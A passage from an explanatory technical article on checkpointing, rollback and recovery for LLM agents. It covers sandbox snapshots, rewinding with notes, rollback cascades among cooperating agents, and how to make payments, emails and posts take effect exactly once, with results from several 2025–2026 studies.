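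Even without a crash, an agent that read the employee list on Monday and sent the document on Friday would make the same mistake of relying on outdated facts. A restore makes the mistake more likely by putting an old reading back into use. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' state whose meaning depended on the surroundings, most often "now" and "current state". They recommend recording the actual time or version instead, much as a log records Q's clock reading.

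The study also looked for actions whose effects persisted in outside services although the restored agent had no record of taking them. These appeared in 2.3% of executions, mainly because few tasks acted on outside services. In a separate test built around such actions, more than 90% of the 96 workflows failed.

### Saving running programs

The slow part of restoring a whole sandbox is restoring its running programs. Wu, Chang and colleagues first tested whether agents need this step. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, crashed each one at a random point and tried to recover with less than the full state. The agent followed its recorded model outputs in one version of the test and used a live model in the other.

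| What recovery restored | Tasks solved, recorded outputs | Tasks solved, live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |

A live model helped when only the conversation survived, presumably because the agent could rebuild some of what was missing. When the files survived too, a live model did worse than recorded outputs. Wu, Chang and colleagues explain that an agent may notice that something is missing and make corrections that disturb the environment further. The difference is only seven tasks out of 50, so it may partly reflect chance. Restarting from the beginning gave correct results, but the median task took 55% longer with a live model and 81% longer with recorded outputs.

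Code repair is less demanding. In a later test on real software issues, restoring the conversation and files was enough to recover every task, because scores depended only on the final patch and the agents rarely left programs running.

Saving everything after every step becomes slow when many agents share a machine. Wu, Chang and colleagues estimated that 100 sandboxes on one computer would produce a median of 17 save requests a second. A file snapshot took no more than 22 milliseconds, but writing out the memory of 64 sandboxes at once, at 1 GB each, took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes, a full save at every step made tasks take up to 3.78 times as long.

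Most of these saves are unnecessary. More than 75% of steps, such as reading a file, leave nothing that recovery needs. The difficulty is identifying them, because shell commands made up 60.4% of tool calls and the text of a command often gives no sign of its effects. A command that runs a script may change a hundred files or none. Crab therefore watches the operating system instead:

1. After each step, a monitor checks for lasting changes to files, running programs and their memory. It ignores temporary files that a command creates and then deletes.
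2. While the model works on its next reply, Crab saves only the parts that changed, and pairs them with the latest copies of the others.
3. If the reply arrives before the save is complete, the proxy holds it back, so the agent can't take its next action until the previous step is safe.

The last rule resembles output commit applied one step late. It protects everything before an action, but the action can reach the outside world before Crab has saved its result.

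Crab recovered every task after one crash per task, and total running time stayed within 1.9% of a run with no crashes or checkpoints. These tests replayed recorded model outputs from tasks the agents could already solve. They show that Crab restored the right state, but not how a live model would continue from it.

Dong and colleagues worked on a different use of checkpoints, in which an agent tries several solutions and repeatedly returns to earlier points. Their test runs averaged 27.8 restores each. From one step to the next, about 12.2% of the program's memory and 0.005% of the file data changed, so their system, DeltaBox, copies only the changes.

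To checkpoint files, DeltaBox freezes the current layer and puts an empty one on top for later changes. To roll back, it switches to an earlier set of layers. For programs, it keeps a frozen duplicate of the process that shares memory with the original until one of them changes, and it writes a copy to disk in the background. DeltaBox makes a checkpoint available only once both the file and process parts are in place. On a restore, it switches the files before the program resumes.

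| Average time | E2B | DeltaBox |
|---|---|---|
| Save | 1,072 ms | 10.83 ms |
| Restore | 425 ms | 1.86 ms |

DeltaBox saves checkpoints while the agent waits for the model, so saving causes no noticeable delay. Over whole search runs, DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time spent on the model and tools, while E2B added 64 to 86%.

The 1.86-millisecond restore time applies only when the frozen duplicate is still in memory. If DeltaBox has deleted it to free space, restoring from the disk copy takes 9.29 milliseconds. A machine crash would destroy the duplicate, so the faster figure applies to undoing a step rather than recovering from a crash. Each frozen duplicate also takes up memory until DeltaBox deletes it.

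Network connections complicate both kinds of restore, since a restored program may expect a connection that the other side has closed. DeltaBox keeps connections to the model in a separate program that it never rolls back. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) trains agents that operate graphical interfaces, and closes existing connections on every restore so that each copy can open new ones. It tests whether the restored screen and task results match the originals, but says that these checks can't guarantee the same future behaviour when outside services are involved.

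### When the recorded decision was the mistake

If the patch at step 2 deletes a check that another page needs and the tests at step 3 fail, exact replay will produce the same bad patch, just as it repeats the software bugs that Lowell and colleagues studied. Sampling the model again is useful here because it may write a better patch.

AgentRewind therefore replays the log up to a point that the agent chooses, and then lets the model decide again:

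1. When its work keeps failing, the agent asks for a list of earlier points, with a summary of what happened after each.
2. It picks one and writes a note about what went wrong.
3. AgentRewind restores the conversation and the files to that point.
4. It adds the note to the restored conversation and calls the model.

Without the note, the model would receive the same conversation as before and might well make the same decision. The method resembles a recovery block, except that the programmer doesn't write the alternative version in advance.

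Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden list of 5 to 12 requirements. After each attempt, a checking program reported the first requirement that the agent hadn't met. With the model GPT-5.4, agents that carried on from where they were solved 62.2% of the tasks, agents that started again with notes on their failures solved 78.0%, and agents with AgentRewind solved 87.8%. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, agents using the same three methods solved 33.7%, 43.1% and 51.2%, though AgentRewind's gain over starting again could be due to chance.

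In one task, the agent had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of image files, leaving six deliberately damaged ones unchanged. It repaired the library, then ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost the repaired library, and failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before the catalogue command, kept the repair and completed the task.

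The researchers then removed one part of AgentRewind at a time:

| What a rewind restores or adds | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Conversation, files and note | 87.8% |
| Conversation and note, with the files left as they are | 43.9% |
| Files and note, with the conversation left as it is | 65.9% |
| Conversation and files, without a note | 51.2% |
| No rewinding at all | 62.2% |

Rolling back the conversation without the files was worse than never rolling back. It left the agent working with files that contained the results of commands missing from its conversation. This is direct evidence that an inconsistent restore can do damage, at least when the agent doesn't know it happened.

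The gains would probably be smaller in ordinary work. Zhuang and colleagues built the tasks themselves, and many involve operations that the usual tools can't undo, which favours rewinding. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks by other researchers, AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%, a gain of about four tasks. The agents also had a checking program that pointed out their failures, and users often can't provide one. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how much time or storage the checkpoints need.

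AgentRewind restores only the workspace folder, and not all of it. If the folder has a Git repository at its top level, a rewind restores the files but leaves Git's record of past versions unchanged. An agent that rewinds past its own commits will still see them in that history, although the files no longer contain the work. Only two of the 82 tasks were open to this problem, but coding agents normally work in folders of this kind.

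## From 2024: cascading rollback among several AI agents

An agent that works alone runs little risk of a domino effect, because every saved copy of its files has a matching conversation. When several agents work together, each has its own conversation, and they often save at different moments, as P and Q did. Developers now build many such groups, typically with a planner agent that splits a goal into tasks and worker agents that carry them out, often in parallel.

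The classical terms apply almost directly to AI agents. In the model by Wu, Li and colleagues, the main agent and each subagent are processes. An agent becomes an orphan if it has acted on a result that another agent's rollback has withdrawn.

Dependencies are harder to identify among agents than between P and Q, which affected each other only through messages. An agent can also depend on another through the result of a finished task, an entry in shared memory, or a file that one agent writes and another reads. In the classical model, each of these counts as a message, with the write as the sending and the read as the receipt. But the orchestrator, the software that hands out tasks, usually tracks only the order of tasks. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues argue in *Tracking State Footprints* (2027) that many failures of agent groups come from reads and writes that the orchestrator doesn't track.

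### One wrong price

Suppose three agents help a company buy 40 office chairs. A researcher collects prices, a writer drafts a recommendation and a buyer prepares the order. All three save their state at minute 0. At minute 8, the researcher misreads a price of 190 euros as 90.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 | The writer asks the researcher to include delivery times |
| 5 | The researcher saves its state |
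| 8 | The researcher writes the price of 90 euros to a shared file |
| 9 | The writer saves its state |
| 10 | The researcher sends the price to the writer |
| 13 | The buyer saves its state |
| 14 | The buyer reads the shared file and sets a budget |
| 18 | The buyer saves its state |
| 20 | The writer sends its recommendation to the buyer |
| 26 | A manager notices the mistake before the order goes out |

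The manager restores the researcher to minute 5. If the framework tracks messages, the rollback spreads as follows:

1. The researcher's return to 5 erases its message at 10. The writer received that message, so it returns to 9.
2. The writer's return to 9 erases its recommendation at 20, so the buyer returns to 18.
3. The buyer has sent nothing, so the rollback stops.

The researcher loses 21 minutes of work, the writer 17 and the buyer 8. But the buyer's state at 18 still contains the 90-euro price that the buyer read from the shared file at 14. The buyer continues with a budget based on the wrong price, and no recorded message links that budget to the researcher. If the framework had recorded the file read, the buyer would have returned to 13 and lost 13 minutes.

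The shared file has to go back too, but restoring the whole folder to minute 5 would erase everything other agents had saved there since. *ACRFence* lists complaints from users of the coding assistant Cursor that an undo also reverted the work of unrelated agents. Also, if the writer hasn't yet read the message from minute 10 when the researcher goes back, the writer may later mistake it for a new one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that self-repairing agents need version numbers, because a rewound agent can conflict with its peers. Strom and Yemini's incarnation numbers served the same purpose.

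So far, the rollback is a cascade but not a domino effect, since no agent has to go back much further than the moment it received the wrong price. It becomes a domino effect if the writer saves only when it finishes a task, as CrewAI agents do by default, because its only checkpoint is then from minute 0. Returning there erases the question it asked the researcher at minute 3, but the researcher's checkpoint from minute 5 still includes that question. The writer's model may ask something else on the rerun, so the researcher also has to return to minute 0 and loses five minutes of sound work. In a longer project where the agents ask each other many questions, the same pattern could roll them back by hours.

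Logging prevents this last step. If the framework has recorded the writer's model outputs and tool results, the writer can replay its first nine minutes and stop just before the price arrives. The writer asks the same question as before, so the researcher can stay at 5.

Logging doesn't help with the price itself, because replaying a log makes the sender repeat the same message, and the manager restores the researcher so that it will send a different one. Every agent that used the price is therefore an orphan, even if every determinant is in stable storage. In this respect the example is closer to the design errors that recovery blocks were meant to handle than to a crash.

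No published study appears to have directly measured how far rollback cascades spread among AI agents or how often they send agents back to the start. Wu, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of companies in which 79% of respondents had reversed an action by an agent. That figure counts respondents, so it doesn't show how many other agents each reversal affected. Most systems couldn't be used to measure this. Ding and colleagues found that, in the vast majority of the systems they surveyed, an agent that had acted on a bad record had no defined set of decisions to repair.

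### Pausing, recording or working apart

The simplest fix is a common save point, where all agents pause, save together and continue. LangGraph does something similar within one workflow by saving after each round of work. If the three agents had saved together at minute 5, they would all have returned there and lost 63 minutes of work in total. With separate saves and complete dependency records, they would have lost 51 minutes.

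The waiting takes more time than the extra rework. Under Shin and Lee's model, three agents whose steps average four minutes wait a combined 10 minutes for every 12 minutes of combined work. A waiting agent makes no model calls, so the company loses time but pays little. Any common save after minute 8 would also contain the wrong price, so the system has to keep older saves.

Recording dependencies avoids the waiting. Mraz and colleagues propose that the orchestrator record a footprint for each task, which lists everything the task reads or writes in its own conversation, the orchestrator's state and outside systems. Two tasks conflict if one writes an item that the other reads or writes. To abort a task, the orchestrator would undo its writes and the tasks that read them, and let the rest continue. This applies the idea of the rollback-dependency graph to tasks.

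The main example is a change to Django, a framework for building websites. One task removes an outdated argument, along with the attribute that stored its value. Three parallel tasks then update the code that used the argument. One of them reads the deleted attribute in a debugging routine that the plan didn't mention. The orchestrator ran the tasks in the planned order, but the final tests still failed. Two of the parallel tasks also changed the same test file. The merge combined the two versions without a warning, so the tests could pass without checking what one of the tasks had set up.

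Mraz and colleagues ran four coding tasks with the models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and averaged the results over five runs. In the Django task, running everything in sequence succeeded. Running tasks in parallel in the planned order took about 40% less time but caused errors. The researchers then showed the failed plan to the planner, which added the missing dependencies. The new plan succeeded with both models and ran 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one. The missing dependencies were discovered only because the first plan had failed, and the system that would record them automatically is still a proposal.

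Writing a record takes almost no time compared with an agent's step. The hard part is making the records complete, because a single shell command can read any file. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs what agents read from their network requests. In *CoAgent* (2026), Lyu, Zhang and colleagues report that this method could not detect 74% of the reads in their coding workload. Recording every read, however, can create too many dependencies. An agent that searches a whole code repository depends on every file in it, so undoing any write there would roll that agent back too. Mraz and colleagues leave open whether to track whole files, single functions or something else.

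The agents can also work on isolated copies and merge them at the end. Until then, a mistake stays in one copy, and rolling back that agent doesn't affect the other agents. This suits agents with separate tasks. The chair-buying agents can't work this way because the writer needs the researcher's price. Some shared systems, such as a production database, can't be copied.

Isolation also misses some conflicts. Lyu and colleagues ran two agents on a live server cluster. One had to find and repair services running a faulty software version, and the other had to set up a trial copy of one of these services. The second agent read the version number before the repair, and the first listed the services before the trial copy existed. Both agents reported success, but the trial copy was left with the faulty version. Because the agents had changed different objects, a merge that compares changes would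 not have detected the conflict.

*BEGIN AI TRANSACTION* (2026) concludes that keeping a fixed view of shared data is enough for workflows that only read that data, but that workflows that also write to shared memory need those writes coordinated.

### When one step can go back alone

Restoring only one step may leave later steps without a valid history if they have already used its output. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this. It studies subtasks of a single agent, which depend on each other much as several agents do.

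In one example, a subtask checks three people's calendars and proposes meeting times. The next subtask picks one and sends invitations. The calendar data then turns out to have been outdated. The framework can restore the first subtask and run it again, but the new proposals may not include the time in the invitations.

DART decides whether to allow such a restore in four steps:

1. It identifies the subtask that failed. If more than one could be responsible, it reruns the whole task.
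2. It checks which points in that subtask are safe to return to. At such a point, the system can still tell which subtask it is dealing with, the subtask has finished a complete piece of work, a rerun would stay inside the subtask, and the rules on outside effects allow a return.
3. It keeps checkpoints at these points and at the start of the subtask.
4. After a failure, it picks the latest checkpoint that doesn't conflict with committed later work or cross a forbidden outside effect. If there is none, it reruns the whole task.

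If each of the three agents were a subtask and the writer had already committed a recommendation based on the price, DART would restart all three from minute 0 rather than restore the researcher to minute 5. This prevents orphans, but in this case it loses as much work as a full domino effect would.

Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling and diagnosis tasks. The table covers failures that occurred after later work had been committed, and gives medians over successful runs.

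| Task | Actions repeated, full rerun | Actions repeated, DART | Recovery time, full rerun | Recovery time, DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | 1 | 25.8 s | 2.5 s |
| Scheduling | 29 | 1 | 34.7 s | 1.1 s |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | 2 | 21.2 s | 2.1 s |

Both methods succeeded every time. Returning the failed subtask to its start failed in all three kinds of task. A cruder method that returned to a fixed earlier stage worked in navigation and diagnosis, where it repeated 4 and 5 actions respectively. In the ordinary cases, DART did no better than returning to the start. LangGraph's own checkpoints, also tested after committed work, succeeded in navigation but failed in scheduling.

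In a separate check of 47 recovery attempts, DART allowed 35 and blocked 12, seven because of outside effects and five because of dependencies. The team judged none of the 35 restores unsafe and none of the 12 blocks unnecessary. Even if the 35 were a random sample, the true rate of unsafe restores could be as high as about 8%.

DART relies on people to define and review the subtasks, their outputs and the rules for outside effects beforehand. Zhuang and colleagues point out that this limits its use with open-ended agents, whose steps nobody can list in advance. DART also responds only to visible failures, such as an error, a timeout or a broken rule. A misread price causes none of these, so DART can't respond until someone notices it.

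### Correcting an agent instead of restoring it

P and Q had to roll back because a recovery system can't explain to an ordinary program that an earlier message was wrong, but an agent can read such an explanation. The manager could tell the writer and the buyer that the chair costs 190 euros and ask them to revise whatever depended on the old price. The writer might need two minutes to change a paragraph, whereas a rollback would discard 17 minutes of work. Mraz and colleagues see this ability as an advantage of agents over database transactions, but they leave open when an orchestrator should ask for revisions and when it should roll back.

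*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) was an early attempt to combine the two. It pairs each operation with a compensation, as in a saga, and records the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, the system follows the dependencies and cancels the hotel and the train. When plans change midway, everyone in the plan returns to the last saved state. The system then merges the old and new constraints, cancels what no longer fits and plans again.

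Chang and Geng tested these ideas on four scheduling problems in March 2025. They discuss individual schedules but give no success rates. In one problem, friends had to reach a wedding by 3:00, and at 1:00 the models received news that an accident had tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan changed a past event by having a driver set off for the airport shortly after 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40. Chang and Geng write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but they also call GPT-o1's schedule feasible.

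*CoAgent* offers firmer evidence for correction. It lets agents work at the same time, and when one changes something that another has read, it sends the reader a notice with the new value. The reader decides whether its work is affected and repairs only that part. Lyu and colleagues compared this with two standard database methods on the server example:

| How the two agents worked | Total time | Trial copy correct? |
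|---|---|---|
| One after the other | 50.2 s | Yes |
| Together, without coordination | 31.8 s | No |
| Together, locking whatever they read or change | 53.1 s | Yes |
| Together, restarting an agent after a conflict | 63.7 s | Yes |
| Together, with notices and repairs | 32.8 s | Yes |

With locks, the agents blocked each other, and the system had to cancel and restart one agent's work. Restarting after a conflict discarded about 32 seconds of work. When the second agent received a notice instead, it corrected one setting 6.4 seconds after the change that caused the problem.

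Across ten pairs of tasks with ten trials each, agents without coordination produced a correct result in 13% of trials. Agents using notices and repairs worked 1.4 times as fast as agents working in turn, with correctness about 5% lower. Restarting was slower than working in turn and used 1.83 times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. In five of the 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

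The researchers built the conflicts themselves, and each test involved only two agents and fairly short tasks. Restarting a longer task would mean redoing more work, which favours repair. But a longer conversation might make it harder for an agent to find everything that a correction affects.

#### Corrections that never end

Two agents' corrections can also trigger each other endlessly. In an example from *CoAgent*, one agent has to set x to half of y, and another has to set y to half of x. If both numbers start at 8, both agents read 8 and write 4. Each then learns that the other number has changed and writes 2, then 1, and so on. Koo and Toueg found the same danger in uncoordinated rollbacks.

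Lyu and colleagues prevent this by giving the agents a fixed order at the start. Corrections go only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets x to 4 and is done. The second learns the new value of x, sets y to 2 and stops. The result is the same as if they had worked in turn. An agent must wait until all earlier agents have finished before it takes an irreversible action, such as making a payment.

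The guarantee covers agents whose work could have been done one after another. In the chair example, the order would be researcher, writer, buyer. The writer's question to the researcher at minute 3 goes against that order, and agents that talk back and forth may have no such order.

### Whether models let go of withdrawn information

Correction works only if the agent stops using the old information. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory outdated without saying so. For example, a user who has mentioned cycling to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model answered only 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a method that checks a drafted answer for outdated assumptions and repairs it.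 The method raised the score on the same benchmark from 0.686 to 0.736 under a strict protocol, but brought no gain on a harder set of questions.

This result and the five misjudged notices in *CoAgent* need not conflict. A notice in *CoAgent* states what changed and the new value, while the models in *STALE* had to work out that something was outdated, in conversations of up to 150,000 tokens. The manager's correction should therefore state both prices and name the work that used the wrong one. But the two studies used different tasks and models, so they don't prove that explicit wording makes the difference.

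A correction also leaves the old text in the conversation, where it can harm the model's later work. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) looked at maths problems whose details arrive over several messages. Models do worse on these than on the same problems given in a single message. Removing the model's own earlier replies recovered part of the loss, and those replies had often distracted or confused the models. Rollback removes such text, which may be one reason agents in the AgentRewind tests did better when their conversation was rolled back along with the files.

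Asking a model to check its work can introduce errors. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) had users question the models' answers. Models corrected 62.1% of their wrong answers to answerable questions when users asked in the most successful way. But when a model had correctly recognised that a question had no answer, questioning it made errors more likely.

The buyer is harder to correct than the writer because it may have stored the conclusion that this supplier is the cheapest without the price it was based on. *PACMI* (2026) includes a benchmark for this situation. In each of its 100 cases, one memory supports a second, the agent uses the second to form a third, and new evidence then overturns the chain. Correcting only the price might leave the buyer's conclusion in place, while a rollback to minute 13 would remove both the price and the conclusion.

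### How errors spread between agents

Whether a wrong result harms the agents downstream depends on what they do with it. The writer might copy the 90 euros into its recommendation, or notice that the other chairs cost about 200 and ask the researcher to check. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) modelled how agents amplify, weaken or correct the errors they receive. With three Qwen models, they measured how single agents respond to errors and from that predicted how errors spread through six kinds of agent workflow. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The correlation was 0.47 when they predicted the outcome directly, without modelling the agents in between.

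*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used records of agents' work to estimate which agents were likely to be wrong. When agents worked in sequence, following the risk over several steps raised the score for these estimates by only 0.03 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Most of the useful information may therefore come from an agent's own work and that of its immediate neighbours.

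In the easiest of the four coding tasks that Mraz and colleagues ran, later agents repaired earlier faults without any coordination, and the work finished up to 2.4 times as fast. The task description already contained all the important dependencies. Outdated information isn't always harmful. In one *S-Bus* experiment, a language model used as a judge flagged corrupted results in 29.1% of runs with outdated shared data and 40.6% of runs with fresh data.

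These studies suggest that a rollback based only on dependencies will often go further than it needs to, though they looked at wrong results and didn't roll any agent back. Such a rollback would send the writer back to minute 9 even if the writer had already doubted the price and left it out of the recommendation.

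## From 2024: agents that email, pay and post

Agents can correct one another or roll back together, but neither remedy can withdraw an email that a customer has already read. Many agents now have tools that send mail, move money or publish text. In rollback recovery, each call to such a tool is an output, so the output commit rule applies to it, as it did to P's payment of 500 euros.

Suppose a software company's agent finishes a repair job, pays the freelance developer 500 euros, emails the customer who reported the fault, and posts a notice on the project's public page. The payment depends on everything earlier in the agent's conversation, namely the user's instructions, the results of tool calls and the model's own outputs. Each of these is a nondeterministic event, so the system must save them all, in a log or a checkpoint, before it sends the payment.

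Before an agent sends a payment, output commit requires saving everything needed to recover the state that led to it, including the newest model output, which contains the payment request. A framework that saves only when a task finishes, as CrewAI does by default, breaks this rule because the money leaves before the save. If the agent got the amount from another agent, that agent's log must also be saved before the payment.

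Logging a payment before sending it adds little delay, because a log write takes almost no time compared with an agent's step. It is harder to deal with a crash that leaves the system unsure whether the payment was sent, or with a payment that was a mistake even though the system can fully recover the state that led to it. The options in both cases depend on the kind of effect.

### Sorting the effects

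An agent can hold back an effect if it doesn't need the result to continue. An email to a customer, for example, can wait until the whole job is done. A system can safely repeat an effect if the receiver recognises the repeat, or if doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. It can compensate for an effect if the receiver offers an action that offsets it.

Some effects can't be delayed, safely repeated or undone. Suppose the agent emails the customer to ask which version of the program they use, and needs the answer for its next step. The email can't wait, the customer would notice a second copy, and the agent can't take back the first once the customer has read it.

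In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) use a similar classification in their system for controlling when agents' actions become permanent. They separate effects that can wait from those that must happen at once. They also class effects as reversible, reversible at a cost (such as a purchase that can be refunded for a fee), or irreversible. They count emails and financial transfers as irreversible, but whether a payment can be reversed depends on the method.

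| Effect | Can it wait? | Can the system repeat it safely? | Can a later action offset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New row in a company database | Yes | With a key | Yes, by deleting the row |
| Card payment | Yes | With a key | Usually, by a refund |
| Instant bank transfer | Yes | With a key | Only if the payee cooperates |
| Stablecoin transfer | Yes | Yes, if it resends the same signed transfer | Only if the payee cooperates |
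| Email to a customer | Unless the agent needs the reply | Not reliably | Only by a second email |
| Public post | Usually | Not reliably, but it can look first | Partly, by deleting the post |

A card payment is the easiest to reverse. The seller can cancel it before collecting the money or refund it afterward, and the cardholder can dispute it through their bank, usually within a few months. A duplicate charge is an accepted reason for a dispute.

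An instant bank transfer in euros reaches the payee within ten seconds, at any hour. The sender's bank can then ask for the money back, but it normally recovers it only if the payee agrees. Companies that use instant payment therefore lose the hours they once had to catch a mistake before the money arrived.

A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer aims to keep its value equal to that of a currency such as the dollar. Nobody can reverse a stablecoin transfer once the blockchain has confirmed it. Some issuers can freeze tokens, which stops the recipient from spending them but doesn't in itself return them. But duplicate payments are easier to prevent than with a bank. On Ethereum, a blockchain that carries several stablecoins, each account numbers its transactions and the network accepts each number only once. A program that stores the signed transfer before sending it can resend it without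 paying twice, but it will pay twice if it signs a new transfer with the next number.

The sender of an email loses control of it when the recipient's mail server accepts it. Microsoft Outlook can recall messages, but only within one organisation. Every email can carry a unique identifier, but mail servers don't have to discard a second message with the same identifier.

The author of a public post can usually delete it, but not the copies already saved by readers, stored by search engines or sent in notification emails. On the code-sharing site GitHub, text that a developer removes from a project's history can stay accessible in other people's copies of the project.

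Mraz and colleagues propose that outside services let agents prepare a change, check it, and then commit or withdraw it, as Flink requires of the systems that receive its output. Many mail programs and publishing sites already offer a simple version of this in the form of drafts. An agent can save a draft any number of times, and only the final call that sends or publishes it needs protection.

### The payment, the email and the post

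The payment should go first, because the email and the notice both announce that the job is finished. A careful framework would proceed as follows:

1. The model outputs a request to pay 500 euros for invoice 81. The framework writes the whole output to stable storage, together with an idempotency key that it creates itself.
2. It shows the payee and the amount to a manager, and saves the manager's approval with a reference to that exact request.
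3. It sends the saved request to the bank with the key.
4. It saves the bank's reply, and only then adds the reply to the agent's conversation.

What a restart does depends on the last record it finds.

| Last record | What the system knows | What the restart does |
|---|---|---|
| None | The bank received nothing | Asks the model again, which may decide differently without harm |
| Request | The bank received nothing | Checks that the invoice is still unpaid, then asks for approval |
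| Approval | The bank may or may not have paid | Sends the saved request again with the same key |
| Bank's reply | The bank paid | Adds the reply to the conversation without contacting the bank |

In the third row, the framework must not ask the model for a new request. If the bank has already deleted the key, the framework must search the list of past payments before sending anything.

The email can stay in an outbox, a list of prepared messages in stable storage, until the payment has gone through. The framework saves the email's text and identifier, writes "sending" beside them, hands the email to the mail server, and then writes "sent". If the framework restarts and finds "sending", it looks for the identifier in the account's sent folder. If the email is there, the framework doesn't need to send it again. If it isn't, the email may still have gone out before the server filed its copy.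 Sending it again is probably right for a notice that a fault is fixed, since a repeat does little harm. If the email demands payment or dismisses an employee, a person should decide whether to resend it.

The agent posts the notice last, because other people's copies make it the hardest action to undo. After a crash, the framework can check the public page for the notice, as the ticket program in the University of Washington slides checked the printer's counter. It should search for something that stays the same across reruns, such as the number of the repaired fault, because the model may word the notice differently each time. A new post can take a moment to appear, so the framework should wait before concluding that the notice is missing.

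### A failure between the action and its record

Wu, Li and colleagues tested what happens without these measures. They built 96 workflows around actions with lasting outside effects, each in two versions. One version acted before saving a record of the action, and the other saved the record first. They caused a failure between the two operations and let the framework resume from its latest checkpoint. They counted a recovery as failed if it repeated an effect that had occurred or skipped one that had not.

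| Action | Workflows | Failed when acting first | Failed when recording first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 (93.8%) | 93 (96.9%) |

Neither order helps, for the same reason as in the example of P and its bank. A missed payment can be easier to discover than a duplicate, because a developer who receives no money will probably complain, while one who is paid twice may not.

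These failure rates apply only when a failure happens at the worst possible point, so they don't describe ordinary use. If a machine crashes once a month and the gap between paying and recording lasts one second, a crash hits that gap in about one in 2.6 million payments. In the researchers' main study, unrecorded outside effects appeared in only 2.3% of executions.

Lost replies are a more common cause of repeated actions than crashes. Mohammadi and colleagues put the usual failure rate of real tool calls at 1 to 10%, although many of those calls fail before they change anything. A badly divided workflow makes repeats more likely. In a LangGraph workflow that Wu, Li and colleagues examined, a single unit of work both paid an invoice and fetched the receipt. LangGraph saved only when the unit had finished, so an error in fetching the receipt was enough to cause a second payment. Putting the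 payment in its own unit would limit the risk to the payment call itself.

Models don't reliably avoid repeating actions on their own. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two benchmarks from 2026. In LIMBO, leading models duplicated a write that was still in progress, or that the system had redelivered, in 56 to 74% of test episodes. An idempotency key on every write reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% in one comparison. In UndoBench, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials.

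Users have had the same problem outside the laboratory. *ACRFence* lists complaints about 12 agent frameworks, including CrewAI users whose agents ran twice and sent emails again, and users of the automation tool n8n whose retries charged customers repeatedly. The closest example involving published work is a report that parallel agents in the coding framework OpenHands made repeated commits (saved changes in a project's history). These individual complaints show that the failures happen, but not how often. According to *ACRFence*, none of the 12 frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once.

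### When the restored agent words its request differently

The payment procedure relies on the framework to create the key and save the request. If the model writes the reference that the bank uses to recognise repeats, it may write a different one after a checkpoint is restored, and the bank would then treat the repeat as a new payment.

*ACRFence*, published in March 2026, demonstrated this with the coding assistant Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B. A simulated bank refused any transfer that reused an earlier reference. The checkpoint came after the agent had checked the payment details and before it paid. In all ten trials with a restore, the restored agent generated a new reference and the bank paid twice. In ten trials without a restore, the bank never paid twice. The trials are few and cover one model, but they support the explanation well, since a randomly generated reference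 will almost never repeat.

Other ways of making the key can fail too. A key computed from the text of the request changes if the model rewords the payment description. A key built from the job and the step number, as in durable execution, works only if the program takes the same steps on every rerun, but an agent may pay the developer at step 7 and, after a restore, email the customer at step 7 instead. A key based on the invoice number stays the same through both changes, but the framework has to pick out the part of the request that identifies the invoice, which differs from tool to tool.

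*ACRFence* proposes a more general check, which it calls replay-or-fork. A layer between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible call with its arguments and result. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. It should ignore fields that vary between runs, such as references and times, and look at those that carry the intention, such as the payee and the amount. There are three possible outcomes:

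- If the new call means the same as a logged one, the layer returns the logged result without contacting the service.
- If it differs in substance, for example in the payee, the layer blocks the call, shows the agent the earlier record and requires an explicit new branch of the work.
- If it uses a credential that the agent has already spent, the layer tells the agent before the call goes out.

Unlike exact replay, the rule allows for a restored agent choosing a different action. An operator may have restored the agent so that it would.

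*ACRFence* reports experiments on the problem but no implementation of the layer, and acknowledges that the comparing model can misjudge. If the company owes the developer two equal instalments, the model might mistake the second for a repeat of the first and return the old receipt, leaving the second unpaid. If it mistakes a reworded repeat for new work, the agent can open a new branch and pay again. The method also depends on a correct list of irreversible tools.

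### Holding effects until other work is finished

Some effects have to wait because competing work is still under way. Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores three travel plans in parallel. The company wants one booking, but the agent has to contact airlines and hotels for each plan to check prices and availability.

Their system, Atomix, gives each tool call a number, called an epoch, and groups calls into transactions. For each resource, such as a file or a customer's account, it keeps a frontier, which marks how far the numbered work on that resource is complete. A transaction with epoch e that touches the resources in a set R may commit only when

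frontier(r) ≥ e for every r in R

Suppose agent A, with epoch 5, and agent B, with epoch 6, both change the same customer account. B's changes stay hidden until A has finished and the frontier can reach 6. If B also works on an unrelated file, that work doesn't delay anyone else. When a transaction fails, Atomix discards the effects it was holding and runs compensations for the others in reverse order, like a saga. It holds irreversible effects until they are confirmed, for example by a person.

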